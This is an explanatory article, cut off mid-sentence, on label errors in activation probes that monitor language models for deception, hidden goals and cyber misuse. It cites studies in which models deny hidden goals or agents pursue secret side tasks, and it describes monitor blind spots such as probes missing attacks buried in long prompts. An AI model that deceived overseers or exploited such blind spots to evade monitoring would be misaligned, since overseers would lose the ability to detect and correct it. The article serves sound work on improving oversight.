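# Label noise in activation probes and concept detectors used for AI oversight

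## What is an activation probe, and where do its labels come from?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a score for some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether an answer is deceptive or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. AI developers use probes as monitors, alongside or in place of a second language model that reads the text itself. They train a probe on labelled examples and test it on others. Some of those labels are wrong, which researchers call label noise.

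The internal state consists of activations, which are vectors of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) fits probes to a single token at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Each probe has 3,584 weights, one for every number in the vector. Probing rests on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that, for example, vectors from deceptive text lie further along one direction than vectors from honest text. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence of exceptions and builds probes that can also use products of activations. The linear probe, which looks for a single direction, is still the usual starting point.

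### From activations to a score

A linear probe computes

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If s exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the text. Many implementations first pass s through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as an estimated probability. This leaves the ranking of examples unchanged.

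A transcript has many tokens but usually only one label, so the developer must also decide which activations to use. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over all tokens, while Wu and Wei's simpler probe uses only the last token's. This choice can greatly affect how many harmful requests a probe misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe with averaging on cyberattack requests placed inside very long prompts. It missed 99% of them, while probes that took a maximum over short stretches of text missed only a few percent.

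One of the two common ways to find w is to take the difference of class means, which is the average activation vector of the examples labelled positive minus the average of those labelled negative.

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The last step is to set b so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages. The smallest version of such a probe uses one example of each class. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) re-created an earlier probe of this kind, built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no". The probe did little better than chance at separating true answers from falsehoods that a model produced while playing a character such as a flat-earther.

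Logistic regression, the second method, chooses w and b together so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Writing p for the sigmoid of the score and y for the label (1 or 0), it minimises the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

over the training examples, normally with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The label enters this formula directly. If the probe gives an example p = 0.99 and the label is 1, the example adds 0.01 to the sum; if somebody has recorded the label as 0, it adds 4.6, and the fit shifts to reduce that cost. In a difference of means, by contrast, one wrong label among a thousand positives moves the positive average by a thousandth of the distance between that example and the rest.

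A probe is one kind of concept detector, which is any readout that indicates whether a named concept is present in the activations. Another kind is the sparse-autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers use labels later, for example to check whether a feature they have named "deception" matches examples of deception.

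### How developers measure a probe

A monitor's detection rate at a given threshold is the share of truly positive examples that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of truly negative examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

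AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every negative example scores above every positive one. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as the probe's error.

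A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter in practice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output might lead to serious harm. Average AUROC on data unlike the training set was above 0.91. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor tested.

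### Why developers use probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The monitored model already computes its activations to answer, so a linear probe adds little more than one vector multiplication. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also tried having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on 8% of queries gave a lower measured error than either achieved alone, although the error bars were wide.

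Activations may also carry information that the text lacks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had two specially trained models deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one model had the goal, so only one denial was a lie. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The labels came from knowing how each model was trained, since nobody could have labelled those transcripts by reading them.

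### Where the labels come from

Human annotators are the most familiar source of labels. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity specialists sorted short prompts into attacks ("How do I execute a SQL injection attack") and harmless questions that resemble them, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax happened. Expert labeling is slow and expensive, and Wu and Wei point out that every newly released model needs its own probe. Labels can be reused for the new model if they depend only on the text, but not if they depend on a particular model's beliefs.

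An LLM judge, a language model prompted to assign labels or scores, therefore does much of the labeling. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each conversation from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake, and separately rate its own confidence. They discarded conversations with middling or low-confidence ratings. Manual checks showed substantial agreement with the judge, but they acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes".

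A third method takes the label from the instruction given to the model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) start with a pair of prompts, one beginning "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person". After each prompt they insert the same factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's reply, and train the probe to tell which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply to keep the probe from simply relying on whether the sentence is true. These labels take little work to produce and always match the instruction, but they may not show whether the model was in any useful sense deceiving anyone, since it did not write the sentence. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompts affected performance more than anything else the researchers varied, accounting for 70.6% of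 the variance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer.

Researchers can also build examples in pairs that differ in one part, which determines the label. Wu and Wei take a fact from a public knowledge base, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and make a false version by changing the answer to "United States Marine Corps". This fails if the new answer is also true, as it would be for someone who had served in both. Hollinsworth and colleagues built about three-quarters of their 163,016 training transcripts by a related method. They take a conversation whose answer is already labeled truthful or deceptive, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supply either "Yes" or "No" as the reply. The existing label determines whether the reply is a lie.

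The last source is the model's own answers in other contexts. Von Klinski and colleagues use these to decide whether a role-playing model is contradicting what it would otherwise assert. They ask the model the same question five times as an ordinary helpful assistant, and keep the question only if the assistant's answer agrees with the facts. If the assistant says that the 1969 Moon landing was real and the conspiracy-theorist character says it was faked, they label the character's answer a "lie". Other researchers might call it acting, and there is disagreement about what counts as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this disagreement by labelling only knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false.

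### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

The effect of a wrong label depends on which dataset it is in. In the training set, it changes the probe's parameters, w and b, and therefore which transcripts the deployed monitor flags. In the test set, it changes the reported detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC, and so what people believe about the probe, but not the probe itself. Developers often use a third set, the validation set, to choose the layer or the threshold. Errors there belong with the training errors because they also change the deployed monitor.

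Test labels can be as hard to get right as training labels. Every classifier that Kramár and colleagues tried missed some prompts in a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and they suspect that mistaken labels are part of the reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on software agents, some of which were instructed to carry out a hidden side task. An LLM judge marked the first step that served the side task, and every step from there to the end of the run counted as positive. If the judge marks a step too early, every honest step from there until the side task actually begins is mislabeled.

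When the same judge labels both the training and test sets, as GPT-4o did for McKenzie and colleagues, a probe that has learned the judge's mistakes will be marked correct for repeating them on the test set. This inflates the probe's measured performance.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety team has 100,000 transcripts, of which 2,000 are deceptive, and uses an LLM judge to label them all. The judge misses 20% of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly marks 1% of the honest ones as deceptive.

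| | Judge's label: deceptive | Judge's label: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly deceptive | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Truly honest | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

The table's rows give true labels (what is actually the case), and its columns give observed labels (what the labelling process recorded). The two disagree on 1,380 transcripts, or 1.4%. Overall accuracy is very weak evidence of a good judge here, because a judge that labelled every transcript honest would be wrong on only 2%.

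Four rates describe the errors more usefully. Two of them start from the truth and run along the rows:

- The label miss rate, ρ₁, is the share of truly positive examples that carry a negative label: 400 of 2,000, or 20%.
- The false-label rate, ρ₀, is the share of truly negative examples that carry a positive label: 980 of 98,000, or 1%.

The other two start from the label and run down the columns. They measure contamination:

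- α is the share of positive labels that are wrong: 980 of 2,580, or 38%.
- β is the share of negative labels that are wrong: 400 of 97,420, or 0.41%.

A false-label rate of 1% turns into 38% contamination because honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by 49 to 1. With π for the true share of positives, here 0.02, the relation is

α = (1 − π)ρ₀ / [(1 − π)ρ₀ + π(1 − ρ₁)]

and the corresponding formula for β is

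β = πρ₁ / [πρ₁ + (1 − π)(1 − ρ₀)]

If the judge labelled a collection that was half deceptive, with the same ρ₁ and ρ₀, α would fall to 1.2% and β would rise to 17%. A judge's error rates on a balanced benchmark therefore do not give the contamination in a set where deception is rare.

Balancing the data afterwards does not help either. Teams commonly train on equal numbers of positive and negative labels. If this team keeps all 2,580 positives and draws 2,580 negatives at random, α and β do not change, but the share of wrong labels in the training set rises from 1.4% to about 19%.

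Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training set are wrong. Exactly half of the labels are positive, so this figure is the average of α and β, and neither can be above about 1.5%. Most of the transcripts had their labels built in from the start, which avoids having to search for rare deception with an imperfect judge. However, the estimate treats another language model's verdicts as correct, so it would miss any wrong label that the model agrees with.

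## What kinds of label error are there, and which occur in practice?

The judge in the worked example misses 20% of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly marks 1% of the honest ones as deceptive, but these rates don't show which transcripts it gets wrong. Its misses might be more or less random, or it might catch nearly every outright lie and miss most of the cases where the model misleads by leaving something out. The error rates would be the same either way, yet the resulting probes would differ, because training can pick up a pattern in the errors but tends to average out random ones.

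A noise model specifies the probability that a label is wrong, given the true label y and the example's content x. Below, ỹ is the observed label, with 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest.

### Noise models

In the simplest model, symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong:

P(ỹ ≠ y | x, y) = ρ

This fits an annotator who occasionally hits the wrong key, or an experimenter who flips labels at random to measure the effect on a probe. If the judge's 1,380 errors were of this kind, ρ would be 1.38%. Because few transcripts are deceptive, only about 28 deceptive ones would be labeled "honest", compared with the 400 that the judge in the example mislabels.

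Class-conditional noise allows a separate rate for each class:

P(ỹ = 0 | x, y = 1) = ρ₁

P(ỹ = 1 | x, y = 0) = ρ₀

A judge told to mark a transcript as deceptive only when it is confident might well miss 20% of deceptive transcripts (ρ₁ = 20%) and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones (ρ₀ = 1%). Errors under symmetric or class-conditional noise are random label errors, since their chance depends at most on the true class and not on anything else about the content x. Under either model, the judge is as likely to miss a crude lie about having run the tests as a carefully worded half-truth.

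Instance-dependent noise drops that restriction and lets the rate vary with the content:

P(ỹ ≠ y | x, y) = ρ_y(x)

The class rates ρ₁ and ρ₀ are then averages. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 deceptive transcripts contain an outright lie and the other 400 mislead by omission, and that the judge misses 5% of the outright lies but 80% of the omissions. It misses 80 outright lies and 320 omissions, or 20% of all deceptive transcripts, as before. The label contamination also remains 38% among the positives and 0.41% among the negatives, because it depends only on the averages.

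Theorists often assume a bounded form of this model, in which every error probability ρ_y(x) is below one half. Each transcript is then more likely to get the correct label than the wrong one, and a majority vote over enough independent labels would choose the correct one. A judge that missed 45% of the omissions and 13.75% of the outright lies would meet this condition and again miss 400 in total. If the judge missed 80% of the omissions, the condition would fail, and adding votes would make the majority more likely to label an omission wrongly.

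### Relabelling to separate random from systematic errors

A systematic error recurs when the same process labels the same example again, which suggests a direct test. A team takes an audit sample, meaning examples that a slower and more trusted process has also labelled. It picks out the ones that the judge got wrong, has the judge label them again, and counts how many of the errors come back. For missed positives the expected share is

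R = E[ρ₁(x)²] / E[ρ₁(x)]

where E is the average over truly positive examples. An example becomes an error in the first run with probability ρ₁(x) and goes wrong again in the second with the same probability, which is where the square comes from. The formula assumes that the two runs are independent once the transcript is given. For false labels, ρ₀ and the truly negative examples take the place of ρ₁ and the positives.

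The next table applies this to three judges that each miss 400 of the 2,000 deceptive transcripts. The last column shows how often two runs of the same judge agree on a deceptive transcript, whether or not they are right.

| How the 400 misses arise | Missed again on a rerun | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance for every deceptive transcript | 80 (20%) | 68% |
| 5% chance for outright lies, 80% for omissions | 260 (65%) | 86% |
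| Always the same 400 transcripts | 400 (100%) | 100% |

All three judges label 80% of the deceptive transcripts correctly, but the judge whose errors are entirely systematic has the highest self-agreement across runs. Two runs of a judge disagree on an example with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the judge's error rate on that example. This probability is zero if the judge always labels the example correctly or always labels it incorrectly. High self-agreement therefore rules out a large amount of random error but doesn't limit systematic error. Detecting systematic error requires the trusted labels in the audit sample.

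The test also depends on what varies between the runs. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors of hallucinations (false or made-up statements in a model's answer) on features of six language models' internal states. Their judge, GPT-4o, ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, settings that make a model's output repeatable. This is good practice for reproducing an experiment, but a rerun under the same settings would agree with the first by design. To make the test informative, the team has to change whatever it regards as incidental, such as the seed, the examples in the judge's prompt and their order, or the person doing the labelling. An error caused by a badly chosen example in the prompt is systematic while that prompt is in use, but it may disappear when somebody replaces the example.

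### Labels inherited from a longer text

So far each example has had a label of its own. Many probes, however, return a score for every token or every step, while the labels describe whole transcripts. Developers then often copy the transcript's label Y to all of its parts:

ỹₜ = Y for every part t

If Y is positive whenever at least one part is, every step of an honest transcript is labelled correctly. But in a deceptive transcript of 50 steps whose only lie comes at step 31, the other 49 steps receive a wrong positive label. The false-label rate ρ₀(x) is 1 for every honest step of a deceptive transcript and 0 for every step of an honest one, so the noise is instance-dependent and exceeds the bound of one half by the largest possible amount. The errors also come in blocks, and relabelling the transcript does not remove them, because its label was already correct.

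Whether an inherited label is wrong depends on what the probe is meant to measure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the steps of long mathematical solutions by two Qwen3 models, labeling every step by whether the final answer was correct. That label is the right training target if the probe is meant to estimate the chance that the solution will end correctly, but it becomes an error when someone reads a low score as a sign that the step itself is faulty. To find where solutions fail, the researchers had the model continue from many intermediate points, 8 or 16 times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Some incorrect solutions were unrecoverable from the start, and some became so partway through, for instance at a sign error. Others remained recoverable at every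 point tested, so labeling all their steps "incorrect" marks steps as failures even though the model could still have succeeded from them.

Labeling shorter spans reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to label each name, date or citation in long answers as supported or not, and gave every token the label of its span. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be false, yet all the tokens count as hallucinated. To compensate, their training loss gradually shifts from comparing every token's score with its label to comparing only the highest score in each span, so one strong response is enough to satisfy a positive label. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) don't label tokens at all. Their detector takes the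 maximum of each learned feature over the whole answer and compares a single score with a single label.

Labels can also lose information when span labels are combined into one label for a whole answer. For long answers, Fujikawa and Sato reuse the span labels that Obeso and colleagues published, and call an answer hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked spans are unsupported. The median answer has 13 or 14 such spans, so an answer of that length whose only unsupported span is an invented name counts as factual. Obeso and colleagues also count spans annotated "insufficient information" as hallucinated, while Fujikawa and Sato's threshold counts only those annotated "not supported", so the same annotations can produce different labels. The broader rule can wrongly label a real but obscure person as hallucinated when a web search finds nothing about them.

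### The labels behind the Iris Cyber Probe

The AI developer Reflection AI has made the most elaborate attempt to label the parts of a transcript directly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Iris Cyber Probe, which reads the activations of its model Beam at every token and gives a score for cyber misuse. The probe was trained on 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations in which software agents carry out long tasks with tools.

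A language model first reads the whole conversation and divides it into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. A judge then labels each chunk, seeing the conversation only up to that point. The judge works through a fixed decision graph of questions about the company's cyber policy, using many calls rather than asking once whether the chunk is harmful. When an answer is uncertain, the judge asks more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if every outcome still reachable gives the same verdict. Otherwise it stays in the conversation as context but doesn't count in training or testing.

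A conversation's label can be wrong for many of its chunks, because many conversations with a harmful request also contain refusals, routine file operations and unrelated work. From the false-alarm rates that Alfano and colleagues report, we can calculate that harmful conversations in their test set contain about 45,000 benign chunks and 25,004 harmful ones. If every chunk had inherited its conversation's label, almost two-thirds of the positive labels would have been wrong, while all the negative labels would have been correct.

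Alfano and colleagues compared chunk labels with whole-conversation labels by training pairs of probes that differed only in which labels they used, with the same architecture, layer and learning rate. They measured AUROC over false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. At the learning rate that gave the best results for chunks, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 for finding harmful requests and 0.863 for finding harmful assistance, compared with 0.641 and 0.614 for the probe trained on conversation labels. On the easier question of whether a conversation contained any harm, the probe trained on conversation labels did slightly better, at 0.958 against 0.947. The pattern was the same at all three learning rates tested. Conversation labels were therefore adequate for sorting conversations but very poor for identifying which part of a conversation to block.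 However, the same judge also labelled the test chunks, which favours a probe trained on that judge's chunk labels.

The rule about disputed chunks excluded very few. Across the test set, 89 of 28,977 request chunks and 10 of 88,313 assistance chunks had no label, fewer than one in a thousand overall. Most of these were requests from real deployment data, where 80 of 16,989 had no label. So the paths through the decision graph almost always led to the same verdict. This is a form of self-agreement, because all the paths apply the same policy through the same judging procedure. If the policy questions don't cover some type of harm, every path will miss it.

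Some of the judge's benign labels appear to be wrong. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of benign conversations, the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign conversations, but 21.0% of the benign-labelled chunks in harmful ones. The researchers read through the latter by hand, and many appeared to contain harmful content that the judge had missed. They did not count these chunks or change the labels. Labelling errors may not explain the whole difference, because this probe has memory and its score might stay raised for a while after a harmful chunk ends. Alfano and colleagues do not report how often their labels match human ones.

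### How often labels match human judgement

Three studies of hallucination do give such figures. Since raw agreement can be high merely because one class is rare, researchers often add Cohen's κ, which compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that two labellers with the same class frequencies would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge in the worked example labels 98.6% of transcripts correctly, but its κ is only 0.69.

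| Study | Labeller | Compared with | Items | Agreement (95% interval) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | One annotator | 50 spans | 84% (71–92%) | – |
| Fujikawa and Sato | GPT-5 mini | Human labels of a public benchmark | 1,853 answers | 95.3% (94.2–96.2%) | 0.91 |
| Alansari and colleagues | GPT-4o | One bilingual expert | 180 answers | 91.1% (86.7–95.0%) | 0.82 |

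The intervals in the first two rows, and the κ in the second, follow from the published counts.

These percentages are not directly comparable. For Obeso and colleagues, 84% means that the annotator and the model differed on 8 of 50 spans, which is too few to show which way the errors tend to go. In a more useful second check, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 known errors, and ran the labelling process on the result. It found 729 of the errors, a miss rate of 19.4%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If one entity in five were invented, those rates would make 44% of the positive labels wrong. Errors inserted into Wikipedia text may be easier or harder to find than a model's own errors.

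Fujikawa and Sato also report both error rates for their judge. It missed 4 of 873 incorrect answers (0.46%) and wrongly marked 83 of 980 correct ones as hallucinated (8.47%), typically answers that were right but hedged or incomplete. They ran this check on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, because labelling their own models' answers by hand was not feasible. These rates exclude 147 of the original 2,000 answers. When the judge called an answer hallucinated, it checked the answer again from its own knowledge, and the researchers discarded the answer if the second verdict was "factual". Had they kept all 2,000, the judge's first verdicts would have matched the human labels on between 88.3% and 95.7% of answers, depending on the human labels for the discarded ones. On the datasets used for the probes, the procedure removed between 2.6% and 24.7% of answers.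 It cannot catch hallucinations that the judge first marked as factual, because those answers are not rechecked.

Alansari and colleagues drew equal numbers of answers that GPT-4o had labelled hallucinated and not hallucinated. The expert, who did not see GPT-4o's labels, agreed with 91.1% of them. Because the study sampled by observed label, the remaining 8.9% is the average of the contamination rates α and β. It does not give ρ₁ and ρ₀, or the share of wrong labels in the full data, where most answers were hallucinated. The expert used the same reference answers as GPT-4o, so a mistake in a reference would lead both to the same error and count as agreement.

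Human labels contain errors too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, a study of language-model judges by Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), two annotators with graduate-level education used reference answers to decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They agreed on 85% of 200 answers in one dataset and 86% of 200 in another. If their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong about 8% of the time, which is no better than some of the judges in the table. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their error rate would be higher.

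Teams can also use human labels to improve the judge before it labels anything. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a model to read another model's activations and list the instructions it was following. They adjusted the prompt of the judge that scored those lists until its verdicts matched human ones, as measured by κ. This included settling cases that the definition had left open. For example, if the list includes "be polite" and the user never asked for that but the context clearly supports it, the judge should not count it as an invention. Without such a rule, a judge and a human can disagree consistently even when both are careful.

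### Evidence that errors follow a pattern

The hedged answers that GPT-5 mini marked as wrong are one pattern in the label errors. Another appeared when Fujikawa and Sato had a judge from a different company, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabel 3,600 test answers. The two judges agreed on 94.1% overall (κ = 0.86), but agreement ranged from 99.7% on trivia answers by two of the models to 88.0% on biomedical answers by the third. On the biomedical questions, Sonnet labeled fewer of every model's answers as hallucinated than GPT-5 mini did, and most of the disputed answers were partly correct lists. Random errors with fixed rates would not be concentrated in one type of answer like this. Agreement between the judges also doesn't establish that a label is correct, since both may make the same mistake.

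Automatic graders, which compare an answer with a stored reference by fixed rules, make the clearest systematic errors. Subhnil and colleagues found that their stored labels marked some correct mathematical answers as incorrect, either because the model answered "true" and the reference was "yes", or because the reference for a true-or-false question was a letter code. These errors recur on every rerun, and they all mark correct answers as incorrect. They could have affected much of the data, because questions with a yes-or-no or letter-coded reference account for 47% of the smaller model's incorrect solutions. However, correcting the labels changed the results little. The probe's AUROC for predicting correctness rose by at most 0.004. The largest change in any reported figure was in the share of one kind of failed solution that the probe missed, which fell from 79.7% to 77.9%.

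Their grader also counted an answer as wrong if it could not parse it, which affected 2,853 incorrect solutions by the smaller model and 2,994 by the larger one. Ahmad and colleagues similarly map any unreadable verdict from their judge to "reject", and Gressel and colleagues give a list no credit for coverage if the judge keeps failing. With these defaults, a formatting problem determines the label, and formatting problems are unlikely to be equally common in short and long outputs, or in plain and unusual ones.

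A judge's errors can also depend on its prompt. Ahmad and colleagues gave a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, four solved examples and varied how many of them showed an accepted answer. The answers to be judged stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the examples. They used the two annotators' verdicts as ground truth, and another language model settled disagreements. Of the 200 answers in the first dataset, 87 were wrong by that standard and 113 were right.

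| Accepting and rejecting examples in the prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 33 (38%) | 30 (27%) |
| 2 and 2, set A | 40 (46%) | 42 (37%) |
| 2 and 2, set B | 33 (38%) | 36 (32%) |
| 3 and 1 | 66 (76%) | 7 (6%) |

If these verdicts served as labels for a hallucination probe, with a wrong answer as the positive class, the label miss rate would be 76% under the last prompt and 38% to 46% under the others. With that last prompt, the judge accepted 86.0% of all answers, compared with 56.5% under the human standard. On the second dataset, it accepted 83.0%, compared with 63.5%. When most of the examples were rejections, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the human rate on both datasets. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepting examples strengthen that tendency, while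 rejecting examples only offset it.

Only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Further evidence supports the direction of the effect: with a single example in the prompt, accepting examples again produced higher scores than rejecting ones, and one of those accepting examples came from a set with the ordinary mix of questions. The study tested a small judge on video questions, not on labels for probes, and a stronger judge may be less affected by the examples. But a team that reuses one prompt for a whole dataset would get this kind of error in every batch, and rerunning the same prompt would not reveal it.

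A judge that reports about the expected share of positives may still be labelling the wrong examples. With set A, one of the two balanced prompts, the judge accepted 55.5% of answers, one point below the human rate, but it was wrong about 82 of the 200. The rates were close because it made about as many false positives as false negatives.

### Which noise model fits which label source

Few real sources of label error produce symmetric noise, apart from clerical slips and labels that researchers have corrupted on purpose. Class-conditional noise is a reasonable model for estimating contamination, where only the average rates matter, but it conflicts with most of the evidence above about how LLM judges fail. Their errors are concentrated on hedged answers, partly correct lists and, apparently, benign-looking steps in harmful conversations, so instance-dependent noise is the realistic model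 for them. It is less clear whether that noise stays within the bound of one half, because a judge with an average error rate of a few per cent can still be wrong most of the time about a small group of examples, such as the omissions in the worked example.

The range of errors a judge can make depends on the information it has. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used a judge to label 10,000 answers to questions about images. The judge had reference answers, and about two-thirds of the questions were yes-or-no, so errors are likely to come from faulty references and awkward phrasing. A judge looking for deception in a transcript usually has no reference and has to infer what the model knew.

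Almost all errors from automatic graders are systematic, and these are also the easiest to find and correct because each follows from a rule. Errors in labels built into the data are similar. Swapping a fact's answer for another, as Wu and Wei do, can produce wrong labels only among the statements labelled "false". When one conversation's label determines the labels of several follow-up questions, a mistake in the original is repeated in each of them. Human annotators' errors probably come from a mixture of lapses, which a second reading would remove, and consistent differences in how people understand the definition. Labels copied from a transcript to its parts need separate treatment, because their error rate depends on how much of the transcript is innocent, not on how carefully anyone labelled it.

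The agreement figures above don't measure the most important quantity, which is how much of the label error is random and how much is systematic, because each comes from comparing two sets of labels once, without a rerun on the known errors. They all concern factual accuracy, so they cannot stand in for figures on deception or misuse, where the definitions are harder to apply. The samples are also too small to break down by type of error. For example, Alansari and colleagues' 180 answers contain 16 disagreements, spread over six models and two languages.

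Finding out whether a judge fails on a rare type of example takes a large random audit. If an auditor checked 30 transcripts that mislead by omission and found that the judge had missed 24, the 95% interval for its miss rate on such transcripts would be about 63% to 90%, clearly above one half. But only 400 of the 100,000 transcripts in the worked example are of this type, so a random audit would have to cover about 7,500 transcripts to find 30 of them. Auditing only the transcripts that the judge had marked deceptive would leave out every one it had missed.

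## How much harm do random label errors do to a probe?

Suppose the judge in the worked example makes only random errors, with the same 20% chance of missing each deceptive transcript and the same 1% chance of marking each honest one as deceptive. Real LLM judges don't behave like this, but the assumption lets us calculate the damage exactly. Given enough data, random errors don't change how the probe ranks transcripts. But they move the threshold and make each label less informative, so the probe needs more labels. The damage can be much worse when there are few labels, and on some datasets even a small rate of random errors can ruin a linear probe.

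### The ranking survives, but the cut-off moves

Let p(x) be the true probability that a transcript with activations x is deceptive. The judge labels it "deceptive" either because it is deceptive and the judge catches it, or because it is honest and the judge wrongly marks it. The probability of a positive label is therefore

p̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)p(x) + ρ₀(1 − p(x)) = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)p(x) + ρ₀

which is 0.79p(x) + 0.01 in the worked example. Since 0.79 is positive, a transcript with a higher p also has a higher p̃, and the order of the transcripts stays the same. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this for a wider family of random errors.

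The values themselves do change. A transcript that is certainly deceptive has an observed probability of only 0.80, and one that is certainly honest has 0.01. A probe that has learned p̃ reaches 50% when p = 0.49/0.79 = 0.62, so a team that flags everything above 50% will overlook transcripts whose true chance of being deceptive is between 50% and 62%. To flag at a true probability of 50%, it should set the threshold at

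(1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2 = 0.405

If both kinds of error are equally common, this formula gives 0.5 and the cut-off does not move.

The cut-off also stays in place if the team trains on equal numbers of positive and negative labels. The balanced probe's 50% point falls where p̃ equals the share of positive labels in the original data, 2.58%. That corresponds to p = 0.02, the true share of deceptive transcripts, and balanced training with correct labels would have put the cut-off at the same point. Balancing therefore protects the cut-off, though it doesn't reduce contamination. Menon and colleagues show that it does so for any error rates when the aim is to minimise balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. For essentially every other measure, finding the best cut-off requires some knowledge of the error rates.

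The points above apply to the exact probability p̃, which logistic regression can only approximate. Its sigmoid ranges from 0 to 1, whereas p̃ levels off at 0.01 and 0.80. So even if the sigmoid of a linear score matched the probabilities of the true labels exactly, it could not do the same for the observed labels.

### The difference of means shrinks but keeps its direction

For a difference-of-means probe, the calculation needs only the contamination rates. A share α of the examples labelled positive are really negative. If the errors are random, these examples are typical of their true class, so the average of the positive labels is

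m₁ = (1 − α)μ₁ + αμ₀

and the average of the negative labels is

m₀ = βμ₁ + (1 − β)μ₀

Subtracting one from the other gives

m₁ − m₀ = (1 − α − β)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The probe's weights keep the same direction but are shorter, by a factor of 0.62 in the worked example, which doesn't affect the ranking. If α + β equaled 1, the two averages would be the same and the labels would carry no information. If it exceeded 1, the probe would point in the opposite direction. Both Menon and colleagues and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) therefore assume that α + β is below 1.

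The constant b is less robust. A cut-off halfway between the observed averages lies (1 − α + β)/2, or 31%, of the way from the honest average to the deceptive one, instead of 50%. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the averages are three standard deviations apart, this shift raises the detection rate from 93% to 98%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 17%, adding more than 10,000 false alarms among the 98,000 honest transcripts. Logistic regression on the unbalanced data flagged too few transcripts, so no single adjustment suits both methods. It is safer to choose the cut-off from the scores of transcripts known to be honest.

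The shrinkage also costs precision. With n examples of each label, the sampling error in the difference of means is proportional to 1/√n. Wrong labels do nothing to reduce that error, but they shrink the difference itself to 62% of its size. To get back to the original ratio, the team needs

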